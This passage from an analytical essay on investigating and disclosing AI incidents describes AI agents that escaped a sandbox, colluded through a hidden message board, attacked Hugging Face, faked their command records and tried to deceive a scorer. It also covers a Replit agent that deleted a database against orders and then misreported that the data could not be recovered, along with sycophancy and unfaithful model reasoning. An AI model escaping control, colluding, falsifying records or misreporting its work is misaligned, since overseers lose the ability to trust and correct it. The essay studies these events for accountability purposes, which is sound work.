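OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, or whether it needed approval. Agents reached the internet through the new server just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July. By that afternoon they were leaving messages again, this time in folder names.

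The July responders seem to have believed that agents had broken into the package server through a software flaw, and that closing the flaw would contain the agents. All the repairs fit that view, and Axios reported after the Black Hat talk that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem. But this account of the responders' thinking is a reconstruction, because OpenAI has not published the tickets or messages that staff wrote that week.

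The diagnosis identified a real flaw, which the agents had used. OpenAI's timeline records three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server on 6 July, all of which failed. But the diagnosis left out that many agents, working on separate tasks, had learned to help one another escape.

This mattered because the behaviour did not depend on the old server. Replacing the server erased the messages, but the research prototype that led the later attack had been training while the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, and thinks this probably made it easier for agents to think of another message board.

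According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The people who had seen the board in May and June apparently did not pass this information on, or not far enough to reach those leaders. This account suggests a failure to share information rather than anchoring, in which the responders would have known about the board but discounted it because they already had an explanation.

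The decision of 27 June is harder to interpret, because those responders did know about the board. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal for agents taking a hacking test, or that the agents could do no harm. OpenAI does not give their reasons. It also describes no alert between 8 and 18 July that anyone saw and explained away, so there is no evidence here for the last step of the sequence, in which people dismiss later signs.

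Outsiders cannot check much of this. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI is also being sued over the attack, so it has an interest in showing that its leaders did not know. But it volunteered the sightings in May and June, even though they are damaging.

Accounts of OpenAI's response have also needed correcting. After the Black Hat talk, Forlini wrote that OpenAI had discovered the agents' messages in early July, and Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had deleted the message board. OpenAI's August post describes the deletion as a side effect of rebuilding the server. A blog post, *What Happened OpenAI and HuggingFace*, concluded that OpenAI had understood what its models were doing and carried on regardless. In a comment below it, updated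 on 11 August, a reader noted that OpenAI had not discovered this at the time.

A weaker version of the blog's criticism still holds. Some employees had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the company had no reliable way to get that information to the people deciding what to repair.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, one would want to know how many similar alerts staff had handled that month and how many had been harmless, but OpenAI has published neither number. It now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts from its new monitoring to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like that would probably have stopped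 the test on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

### Two explanations of a flattering ChatGPT

OpenAI explained the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 twice in four days. It published the first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April, the day after it began withdrawing the update. It said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to adjust its training and its instructions to the model, and to let more users try updates before launch.

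The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May and discussed the training. OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It suspected that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory generally had this effect.

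The larger addition concerned the decision to launch. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI released the model, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.

The first explanation, on 29 April, was therefore incomplete, and it suggested that OpenAI only needed to train its model differently. By 2 May it was clear that the same launch process could have let through a differently trained model with some other fault that nobody was measuring. OpenAI said it would now block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was testers' judgment and the metrics looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its pre-launch tests.

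When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, included sycophancy scores. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had evidently begun to measure the problem and had reduced it on its own test. The scores aren't enough to tell which change caused the flattery in April, or whether a tester's unease would now be enough to stop a launch.

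Withdrawing the update worked before OpenAI had a full diagnosis because it removed all the suspected causes at once. A comparable step in July 2026 would have been to revert to model versions from before the message board, and *What Happened OpenAI and HuggingFace* argues that OpenAI should have done this. But OpenAI would have lost weeks of training, and if its account is right, the people in charge of the response did not know there was a reason to consider reverting.

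### Asking the system what went wrong

A developer can now ask the failed system for a diagnosis. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding company. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

According to Lemkin's public account, the agent told him it had panicked and that he could not recover the data by returning to an earlier version. He tried anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand.

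The statement about recovery concerned Replit's software, so Lemkin could test it in minutes, but he had no comparable way to test the statement about panic. People often say they panicked after making a serious mistake, and a language model trained on their writing can produce the same explanation whether or not anything like panic took place. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. That change would help regardless of why the agent had deleted the data.

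In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but did not match the calculation they had observed.

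The reasoning a model writes before answering can also omit what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints about the answers to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the remaining cases, an investigator reading the reasoning would not have seen what changed the answer.

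Some evidence suggests that models can report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a known concept, such as a particular word, in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and very rarely reported one when none had been planted. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But a developer investigating a failure doesn't know the right answer in advance, and so can't tell an accurate report from an invented one without other evidence.

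The agents' written reasoning was nevertheless some of the best evidence about the Hugging Face attack. They wrote it during the attack, before anyone asked them to explain themselves. OpenAI found that they wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents that wanted to falsify the record of their actions showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning. But iTnews reported that the investigators could not rule out that the AI they used to read most of the reasoning had misled them.

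Agents can reason candidly and still be wrong about the system around them. An engineer who took the agents' worries about the scorer as a description of the test would have looked for a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

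## When to disclose and how to word a first statement

An early statement lets the people affected by an incident protect themselves and leaves less room for rumour. But an organisation knows least about the cause in the first few days, so an explanation it gives then is more likely to be wrong.

Early disclosure conflicts less with accuracy than it seems to, because an organisation can report an event before explaining it. On 16 July 2026, three days after cutting off the agents that had broken into its systems, Hugging Face told its users about the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised them to replace their access tokens, the codes that let software log in on a user's behalf. The company did not yet know which AI model had carried out the attack, but users did not need that information to replace their tokens.

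### Reporting the event and explaining it

Most protective steps depend on what happened, not why. The hospital's patients need to know that their appointments are gone and how to get new ones, but they can wait a week to learn the cause.

The main exception is a fault that also threatens other organisations. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a program companies use to store software packages, so Artifactory's other users were at risk. OpenAI told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw and first named the product publicly on 28 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Telling the maker first makes sense because a public description of an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers. A developer can pass on a narrow technical finding like this without claiming to know why the whole incident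 happened.

There can also be good reasons to delay telling the public about the event itself. An announcement might warn an intruder who still has access. Hugging Face spent the days before its notice closing the way in, rebuilding the affected machines and cancelling stolen credentials. But this reason for delay ends once the intruder has gone, and it seldom applies to an accident such as the cancelled appointments.

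### Does silence about the cause invite speculation?

If an organisation gives no cause, other people will suggest one, and their version may be worse. The strike on the school in Minab best supports this objection, because a theory about AI from a local news site spread while the US government published no findings.

The Hugging Face case fits the objection less well, because speculation continued after OpenAI had given a cause and a motive. Two days after OpenAI's statement, Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in his title whether this was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Some readers evidently thought OpenAI stood to gain from making its models look powerful.

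More evidence seems to have helped. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* sympathises with people who found the story hard to believe, but finds plenty of evidence for it in the detailed timeline Hugging Face published on 27 July. One blogger's opinion doesn't reveal much about the public's, but people who doubt an explanation have little reason to stop guessing if it comes without evidence.

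An official guess may also be harder to correct than the rumour it replaces, since corrections tend to work less well when the false claim came from a credible source. So the objection is strongest when the guess is probably right or the rumour is dangerous. If a rumour were leading patients to stop taking their medicine, the hospital should contradict it immediately, but it could do so without offering its own explanation.

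Communications staff sometimes worry that denying a rumour will spread it to people who had never heard it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested this by showing some people a correction without the original false claim. Across three experiments with 1,156 participants, such corrections did not make people rely more on the false claim, either immediately or a week later. The one sign of harm appeared when participants had reason to distrust the correction, in their written answers but not in their ratings. A company that many people distrust should therefore be a little more careful about denying rumours that few have heard.

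The remaining problem is open-ended silence. An organisation can reduce it by announcing the date of its next update and keeping to it even if it has learned nothing new. Journalists then have something to report besides theories. I know of no experiment that tests whether this reduces speculation about AI incidents.

### Whether a quick correction works better

Experiments give only mixed support for the idea that an organisation should correct a false explanation as fast as possible. In *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, Rich and Zaragoza (2020) gave people news reports containing a false claim and corrected it either immediately or after a delay. The delayed corrections worked at least as well as the immediate ones.

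*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 2,683 participants read true and false headlines from social media. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before, during or just after reading each headline. A week later, all participants rated the headlines' accuracy. Compared with those who had seen no tags, people made 25.3% fewer mistakes if they had seen the tags after reading, 8.6% fewer if they had seen them during reading, and 5.7% fewer if they had seen them beforehand. People may remember a verdict better when they have already formed their own view, which the verdict then confirms or contradicts.

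These results appear to conflict with Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, in which corrections worked less well after a longer delay. The experiments differ too much to settle the question. A tag on a headline takes a second to read and gives no cause, whereas an official explanation can connect everything a reader knows about an incident.

None of this justifies publishing a guess and correcting it later. Both experiments compared times for correcting a claim that participants had seen or were about to see, whereas the organisation can choose not to make the claim at all.

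Laboratory experiments also omit some reasons to correct an explanation quickly, because participants could not cancel a contract or repair the wrong part while they waited for the correction.

Corrections also become less effective over time. In an experiment in *You don't have to tell a story!*, corrections reduced reliance on a false claim less when participants answered questions after a delay than when they answered immediately. Participants' scores on a memory test of the story fell from 81% to 62%. An organisation that corrects itself in July should therefore repeat the correction in its final report in August.

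### Warnings and stated uncertainty

A company can warn readers that its first account may change. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested two kinds of warning in *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2010). Before participants read a news report that later withdrew one of its claims, some received a general reminder that the media do not always check facts before publishing, and others received a specific warning that described the continued influence effect in detail.

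The specific warning reduced reliance on the withdrawn claim but did not eliminate it, and the general warning reduced it less. Combining the specific warning with an alternative explanation worked better than the warning alone, but the claim still had some influence.

Official statements usually contain something closer to the general warning. OpenAI called its findings of 21 July preliminary, but the press repeated its account of the motive anyway. A label at the top of a statement does little to show which sentences are guesses. Putting the doubt next to the uncertain claim seems more promising, though Ecker and colleagues did not test that.

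Stating uncertainty may also protect trust in the organisation when its account changes. Batteux and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Negative Consequences of Failing to Communicate Uncertainties During a Pandemic*, a randomised online trial in Britain. Participants read an announcement about COVID-19 vaccines that sounded either certain or uncertain, and later received conflicting information. Trust fell less among those who had read the uncertain version.

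Admitting doubt appears to reduce trust only slightly at first, though the effect depends on the wording. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range around a figure lowered trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. The hospital would therefore do better to write "between 280 and 350 appointments" than "about 300, although this may change".

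These two papers measured trust, whereas Ecker and colleagues measured reasoning. A reader could keep trusting the hospital because it had admitted doubt and still blame the vendor's update in June. Admitting doubt is also of little use if the hospital expresses the same doubt about everything. If it is sure it has switched the assistant off, it should say so plainly.

### Disclosing bad news first, or denying it

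Organisations that reveal their own bad news generally fare better than those that let somebody else reveal it. Researchers call revealing it first "stealing thunder", a term they also use for lawyers who mention a weakness in their case before the other side can. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen compared people's reactions to a crisis when the company disclosed it and when another party did. People rated the company as more credible when it spoke first, and those who found it more credible tended to see the crisis as less severe.

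Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen's finding concerns how people judge a company that discloses, not how much of the truth it has told them. A company may gain credibility by disclosing only part of an incident before anyone else can describe the whole, so readers should be wary of early disclosures. Cruise's prompt first statement, for example, left out the dragging.

Denial can also work, at least for a while. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed people a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. An apology also worked better if later evidence showed that the accused was guilty, and a denial worked better if it showed that they were innocent.

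*Debunking the Myth of Denial's Effectiveness in Crisis Communication* (Coombs, Holladay and Claeys, 2016) found that a company that denied responsibility and then turned out to be responsible suffered more damage to its reputation than one that had accepted responsibility from the start.

An organisation often doesn't know in the first few days whether it is responsible for an incident. Tesla correctly said that someone had been in the driver's seat in the Spring, Texas crash, but AECL wrongly told a hospital that its machine could not have caused a patient's burns. A denial at that stage is a premature explanation unless the organisation has already checked the evidence that could disprove it.

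### What Hugging Face published in July 2026

Hugging Face's statements are a useful test of this advice. The company was the victim and had less reason than OpenAI to minimise the attack, but it still had to revise several claims.

In its 16 July notice, it reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It said it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice, and for those claims he is right.

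The notice was weaker on the attacker's identity. Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model had powered the agents, but then suggested either a hosted model tricked out of its restrictions or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Both suggestions were wrong, because OpenAI was running its own models. Offering two plausible options can make readers think the question is nearly settled. It would have been enough to say that the model was unknown.

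An imprecise figure also spread. Hugging Face wrote of "tens of thousands of automated actions" in the same sentence that said its log held more than 17,000 events. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the larger-sounding phrase. There may have been other actions that nobody recovered, but the log did not support "tens of thousands", which implies at least 20,000.

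On 27 July the company published a much fuller account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It then edited that account several times over the next few days:

| Subject | 16 July | 27 July, early wording | Wording after the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Movement between systems "over a weekend" | Wording that the company later corrected | About 4.5 days in all, about 2.5 of them inside Hugging Face |
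| Outside launch point | "Public services" | A sandbox on a third-party provider's infrastructure | A test program hosted by a user of that provider; ExploitGym's maintainers not involved |
| Customer files | Still under assessment | ExploitGym and CyberGym "challenge solutions" in five datasets | Five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges and solutions |

The duration matters to anyone deciding which logs to search. The first recovered action came at 02:28 Universal Time on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, but the agents spent the first two of those days outside Hugging Face. TweakTown's *Victim of first autonomous agent cyberattack explains what happened and why* describes the whole period as a 4.5-day hack of Hugging Face's production systems. The article has no visible date, so it may predate the correction, in which case it isn't an example of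 the error persisting.

The wording about the launch point was true but easy to misread. On 28 July, Willison (2026) quoted it and added that the provider was Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A reader could have concluded that the agents had broken into Modal. Modal said in its own statement that its platform was not compromised and that a customer had left open a program that would run any code sent to it by anyone on the internet.

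People could also have blamed the researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who created ExploitGym and CyberGym. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 29 July that the agent had reached infrastructure "tied to CyberGym". One of the researchers, Jingxuan He, said he did not know who had set up that copy of CyberGym, according to The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026). On 30 July Hugging Face added that the ExploitGym team had not helped run OpenAI's test. Dubach writes that an unknown party had set up the exposed program and labelled it CyberGym, and that the program had an opening the original software lacks.

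The edit about customer files softened a claim that bore directly on motive. If the five datasets were the solutions, taking them looked like stealing the answers. The new wording left open what each file contained, but Axios had quoted the stronger version the day before the change. The edit didn't show that the stronger version was wrong, and OpenAI later reported that its agents had downloaded private CyberGym files.

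In the version that Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quoted on 3 August, Hugging Face still believed that the agent had wanted to steal the test solutions, but it introduced this with "as far as we were able to infer" and "we believe". This wording honestly reflected its evidence, because it had the agents' commands but not their reasoning. When Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, they were replacing a view that Hugging Face had presented as an inference.

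The company was less clear about marking its edits. Its blog page links to a public history on GitHub, a site for storing and tracking changes to code, where a programmer can see exactly which words changed and when. Most readers will not look, and nothing in the passages on Schneier's blog would alert them that the wording had changed. Forlini reported that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" its account to clear Modal. Dubach, who links to the individual edits, describes the same practice but argues that the real failure would be to change claims silently.

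OpenAI (2026) instead added updates under dated headings and left its original text in place. The updates are easier to notice this way, but people can still quote the outdated text. It is better to change the original sentence and add a dated note beside it with the old wording and the reason for the change.

Hugging Face's first notice also needed such a note. On 25 November, four months after OpenAI had identified its models, the page listed the attacker's model as "still not known", with no visible update. Readers who found the page through a search engine would have had to look elsewhere for an answer Hugging Face had known for months.

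### What the law requires

Most legal deadlines are for reporting incidents to authorities rather than to the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their reporting duties under the Act.

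| Rule | What starts the clock, and how long it runs | Must the first report state a cause? | Are follow-up reports compulsory? | Does the public see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | No, but the developer may amend its report | Only an annual summary without names |
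| New York, RAISE Act | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one, in the bill passed in 2025: 72 hours | No | Not in the 2025 bill | No duty to publish individual reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood, with an outer limit of 15 days from awareness; 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No full analysis, but the report depends on a likely link to the system | A complete report must follow an incomplete one | Not routinely |
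| EU code of practice | Awareness of the model's involvement: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The chain of events, as far as known; the root-cause analysis can come later | Yes, at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Not routinely |

The New York entry needs a qualification because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Her announcement described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred, which could be later than when a developer has reason to suspect one.

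None of these rules requires a developer to name a full cause in its first report. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer can therefore honestly say that it does not know why the event happened.

But a developer may need some explanation of an event to decide whether it qualifies. Under SB 53, for example, a critical safety incident includes a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that assumes the behaviour was a simple mistake may conclude that it has nothing to report. A premature explanation can therefore distort a report or prevent the developer from filing one.

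The date of discovery can also be disputed. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July. If each rule had been in force and applied to the attack, the deadlines counted from that date would have been 23 July for New York, 4 August for California, and 25 July under the code, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before all three deadlines. But in May, some of its staff had seen agents reaching the internet, and a regulator might ask whether a company has discovered something when only its on-call engineers know about it.

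The code comes closest to staged reporting, with initial, intermediate and final reports, much as air accident investigators publish a preliminary report before their final one. But the public may see none of the code's reports. Confidentiality can encourage candour and protect security details, but it could also let a company give a regulator a careful, dated list of unknowns while giving the press a confident story, and outsiders could not compare the two.

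### A model first notice

Dubach labels claims about the Hugging Face attack as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. The same labels would work in the hospital's Monday statement. The notice below leaves out the vendor's update because nobody has checked it yet, and even mentioning it could leave readers convinced that it was the cause.

> **Cancelled appointments: first notice, Monday, 9:00.** If you have an appointment this week, call the booking desk before you travel. If you need urgent care, come in as usual. We know that our AI scheduling assistant cancelled appointments between Saturday morning and Sunday night. We switched it off at 7:30 today, and our staff are now making all bookings by hand. We think it cancelled between 280 and 350 appointments, based on the records of five of our six clinics and an estimate for the sixth. We do not think it changed any operations, because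 it has no access to the operating schedule, but we are checking. We do not know why it cancelled the appointments, or whether we, a supplier or both could have prevented it. We have kept its logs and settings as they were when we switched it off. We will post an update on this page on Wednesday at noon, even if we have nothing new to report.

On Wednesday, the hospital changes the estimate in the notice and adds a line directly below it:

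> **Corrected Wednesday, 12:00.** On Monday we estimated between 280 and 350 cancelled appointments. We have now checked all six clinics, and the number is 340. We still do not know the cause.

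## Investigation practices that keep explanations open

A notice that admits the cause is unknown is useful only if somebody then investigates with an open mind. Investigators can also settle on an answer too early, and the companies they rely on for evidence may want them to. Air accident investigators have dealt with both problems for decades, and several proposals for investigating AI incidents borrow from their methods.

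### How air accident investigators work

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets international rules for investigating crashes. Investigations must aim only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country in charge must protect the evidence, including the wreckage and flight recorders. It must send out a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within a year if it can. If significant new evidence appears later, it must reopen the investigation.

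A preliminary report sets out what investigators have found so far and normally leaves the cause for later. The NTSB does this for road crashes in the United States. About two months after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the agency published what the car's sensors had recorded. It named a probable cause about a year and a half after that.

Investigators need help from the companies whose products failed, because few other people understand those products as well. The NTSB makes such a company a "party" to the investigation, so its engineers work alongside the board's staff and see evidence as it comes in. In return, the company agrees not to release or interpret that evidence in public without the board's permission. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though courts may use its investigators' factual reports.

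AI companies have a similar reason to keep quiet. According to an essay from the AI Incident Database, they rarely share their incidents because people must establish harm to sue for damages, and an incident record documents harm. Separating safety findings from blame should make companies more forthcoming, but it would not protect them from plaintiffs or prosecutors who gather their own evidence.

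### Tesla in 2018 and Boeing in 2024

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation. A week after the crash, the company said that Huang had received several warnings earlier in the drive to hold the wheel, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before impact. In April the company added that the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention.

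The NTSB announced on 12 April that it had removed Tesla from the investigation for releasing information before the board had checked it. Tesla replied that it had chosen to leave because staying would have meant saying nothing for a year or more while others made misleading claims.

The board's preliminary report in June added context to Tesla's account. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. In the last three seconds it had sped up from 62 to about 71 mph. The final report, in 2020, found that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier, which Tesla had left out. It supported Tesla's claim that Huang had not been paying attention, finding that he failed to react because he relied too much on Autopilot and was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

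Boeing broke the same rule six years later. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. In its preliminary report, the NTSB established that four bolts had been missing but did not say who was responsible. In June a Boeing executive told reporters at a factory briefing what the company thought had gone wrong. Two days later the NTSB accused Boeing of sharing unpublished information, speculating about causes, and portraying the investigation as a search for the person who did the work. In its final report, in 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

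As a penalty, Boeing lost access to the information the investigation produced and could not question other participants at the public hearing. But it remained a party, so its agreement with the board still applied. Removing Tesla as a party had the odd effect of freeing it to say whatever it liked.

Neither penalty would work as well on an AI developer. Losing access hurts a company only if the investigators have evidence that the company lacks, such as wreckage or a flight recorder. A developer usually holds the logs and the model. An investigator would need the legal power to take copies before it could offer access in exchange for the developer's silence about the cause.

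### Delay, secrecy and early verdicts

Tesla's complaint about having to stay silent is partly fair. The Mountain View investigation took 23 months, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. The NTSB can recommend urgent repairs before it finishes, but this does not let a company answer a false accusation. To address this, the board could check and publish a specific fact at the company's request.

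Transport investigators also keep some evidence secret. US law forbids the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings. According to WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, the agency temporarily withdrew documents from thousands of investigations in May 2026 because images it had published let people reconstruct the cockpit audio of a UPS plane that crashed in Louisville. AI had made this easier. Investigators of AI incidents face a similar risk, since a published transcript could contain working passwords or a method of attack.

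Readers may also treat preliminary facts as a verdict. In June 2025 an Air India plane crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. A month later, India's investigators reported that the switches controlling fuel to both engines had moved to "cutoff" about a second apart. One pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other had replied that he hadn't. The investigators named no cause, but some news outlets suggested that a pilot had crashed the plane deliberately. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, called such coverage premature and speculative.

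This is unsurprising given the warehouse-fire experiments, since people who know about an effect but not its cause tend to assume one. Leaving the switches out of the report would have hidden the most important fact known at the time. Listing the questions that fact left open, such as who or what had moved the switches, might have helped, though there is little evidence on whether such lists keep readers from assuming a cause.

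### METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI

The inquiry by METR and Redwood into the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout. Wijk and colleagues first planned to spend two days at the company, from 29 to 31 July 2026. OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free, by their estimate about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's account, a model first gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June. The final meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had published earlier, and covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had hidden their actions or collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether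 the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. This limited the causes the inquiry could find. One researcher pointed out that agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they followed instructions from other agents on the message board. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this because training was out of scope, but they could examine the test's impossible tasks as a cause.

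For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the break-in worked, but it doesn't reliably show what else the agents were doing. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had come into contact with the main message board, some of which were also in the first set.

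To check for gaps in their transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity. Even this larger set contains only agents that found the board, so investigators can learn little from it about the rest of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

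Wijk and colleagues could interview staff, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype behind most of the attack, so they could only read what the agents had already written. They could not run the prototype with different instructions to see whether the behaviour stopped, as researchers had done with the models that seemed to resist being shut down.

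OpenAI's right to remove non-public information also limited what readers could check. The investigators' private report to the company included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research prototype. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they had noted in the text.

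### Altered records and unreliable readers

Some of the evidence came from agents that had been trying to falsify it. A search found 96 transcripts in which an agent had successfully faked part of its command record. The search missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board, so the true number is probably higher. But the investigators saw no sign that agents had done this on a large scale.

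The copy of the message board has a different weakness. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could have changed or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it, but had no transcripts from those days to check.

The AI agents that did most of the reading for the investigators produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check in the time available. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the attempt was deceptive.

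The third error was typical of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, which often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught one, and they worried that reading about agents conspiring might encourage the model to conspire too.

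As a check, OpenAI could use another company's model for some of the work, since that model would be less likely to share the biases of OpenAI's own. OpenAI might refuse to send its agents' private reasoning to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own computers. People could also read a random sample of transcripts in full before seeing any AI summary. Neither check has direct experimental support in incident investigations.

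### Whether the terms were worth accepting

Wijk and colleagues defend their early access by arguing that it is very valuable to bring in outside researchers while a company is still investigating, and they call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They also disclose a conflict of interest, since METR needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

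Others blame OpenAI rather than the investigators. They argue that the company insisted on restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent inquiry. They think a company that wants that credit should give a neutral investigator the kind of access the NTSB has and let the investigator decide what to publish. If companies won't do this voluntarily, legislators should require it for serious incidents.

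The inquiry's results support part of each argument. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive five weeks after it appeared, so the company's control over the text did not stop them from reaching an unwelcome conclusion. A new law could not have produced an answer that quickly. But the inquiry's terms kept them from examining OpenAI's training methods and conduct, where the most embarrassing causes may lie.

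OpenAI's report covered some of what Wijk and colleagues could not examine, but they did not see it before publication or check its claims. Forlini noticed that the report also left out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues had described the instructions only in general terms, including a requirement that agents use the intended flaw, so outsiders still cannot tell whether different wording might have changed what happened.

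### Clues on the public internet

A third group investigated the attack without going to OpenAI. On 11 September, three people at the start-up Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. While looking for traces of this, they found a chain of shortened web links. Each link led to a piece of code and the identity of the next link. Together, the pieces made a program that scanned Hugging Face's internal network.

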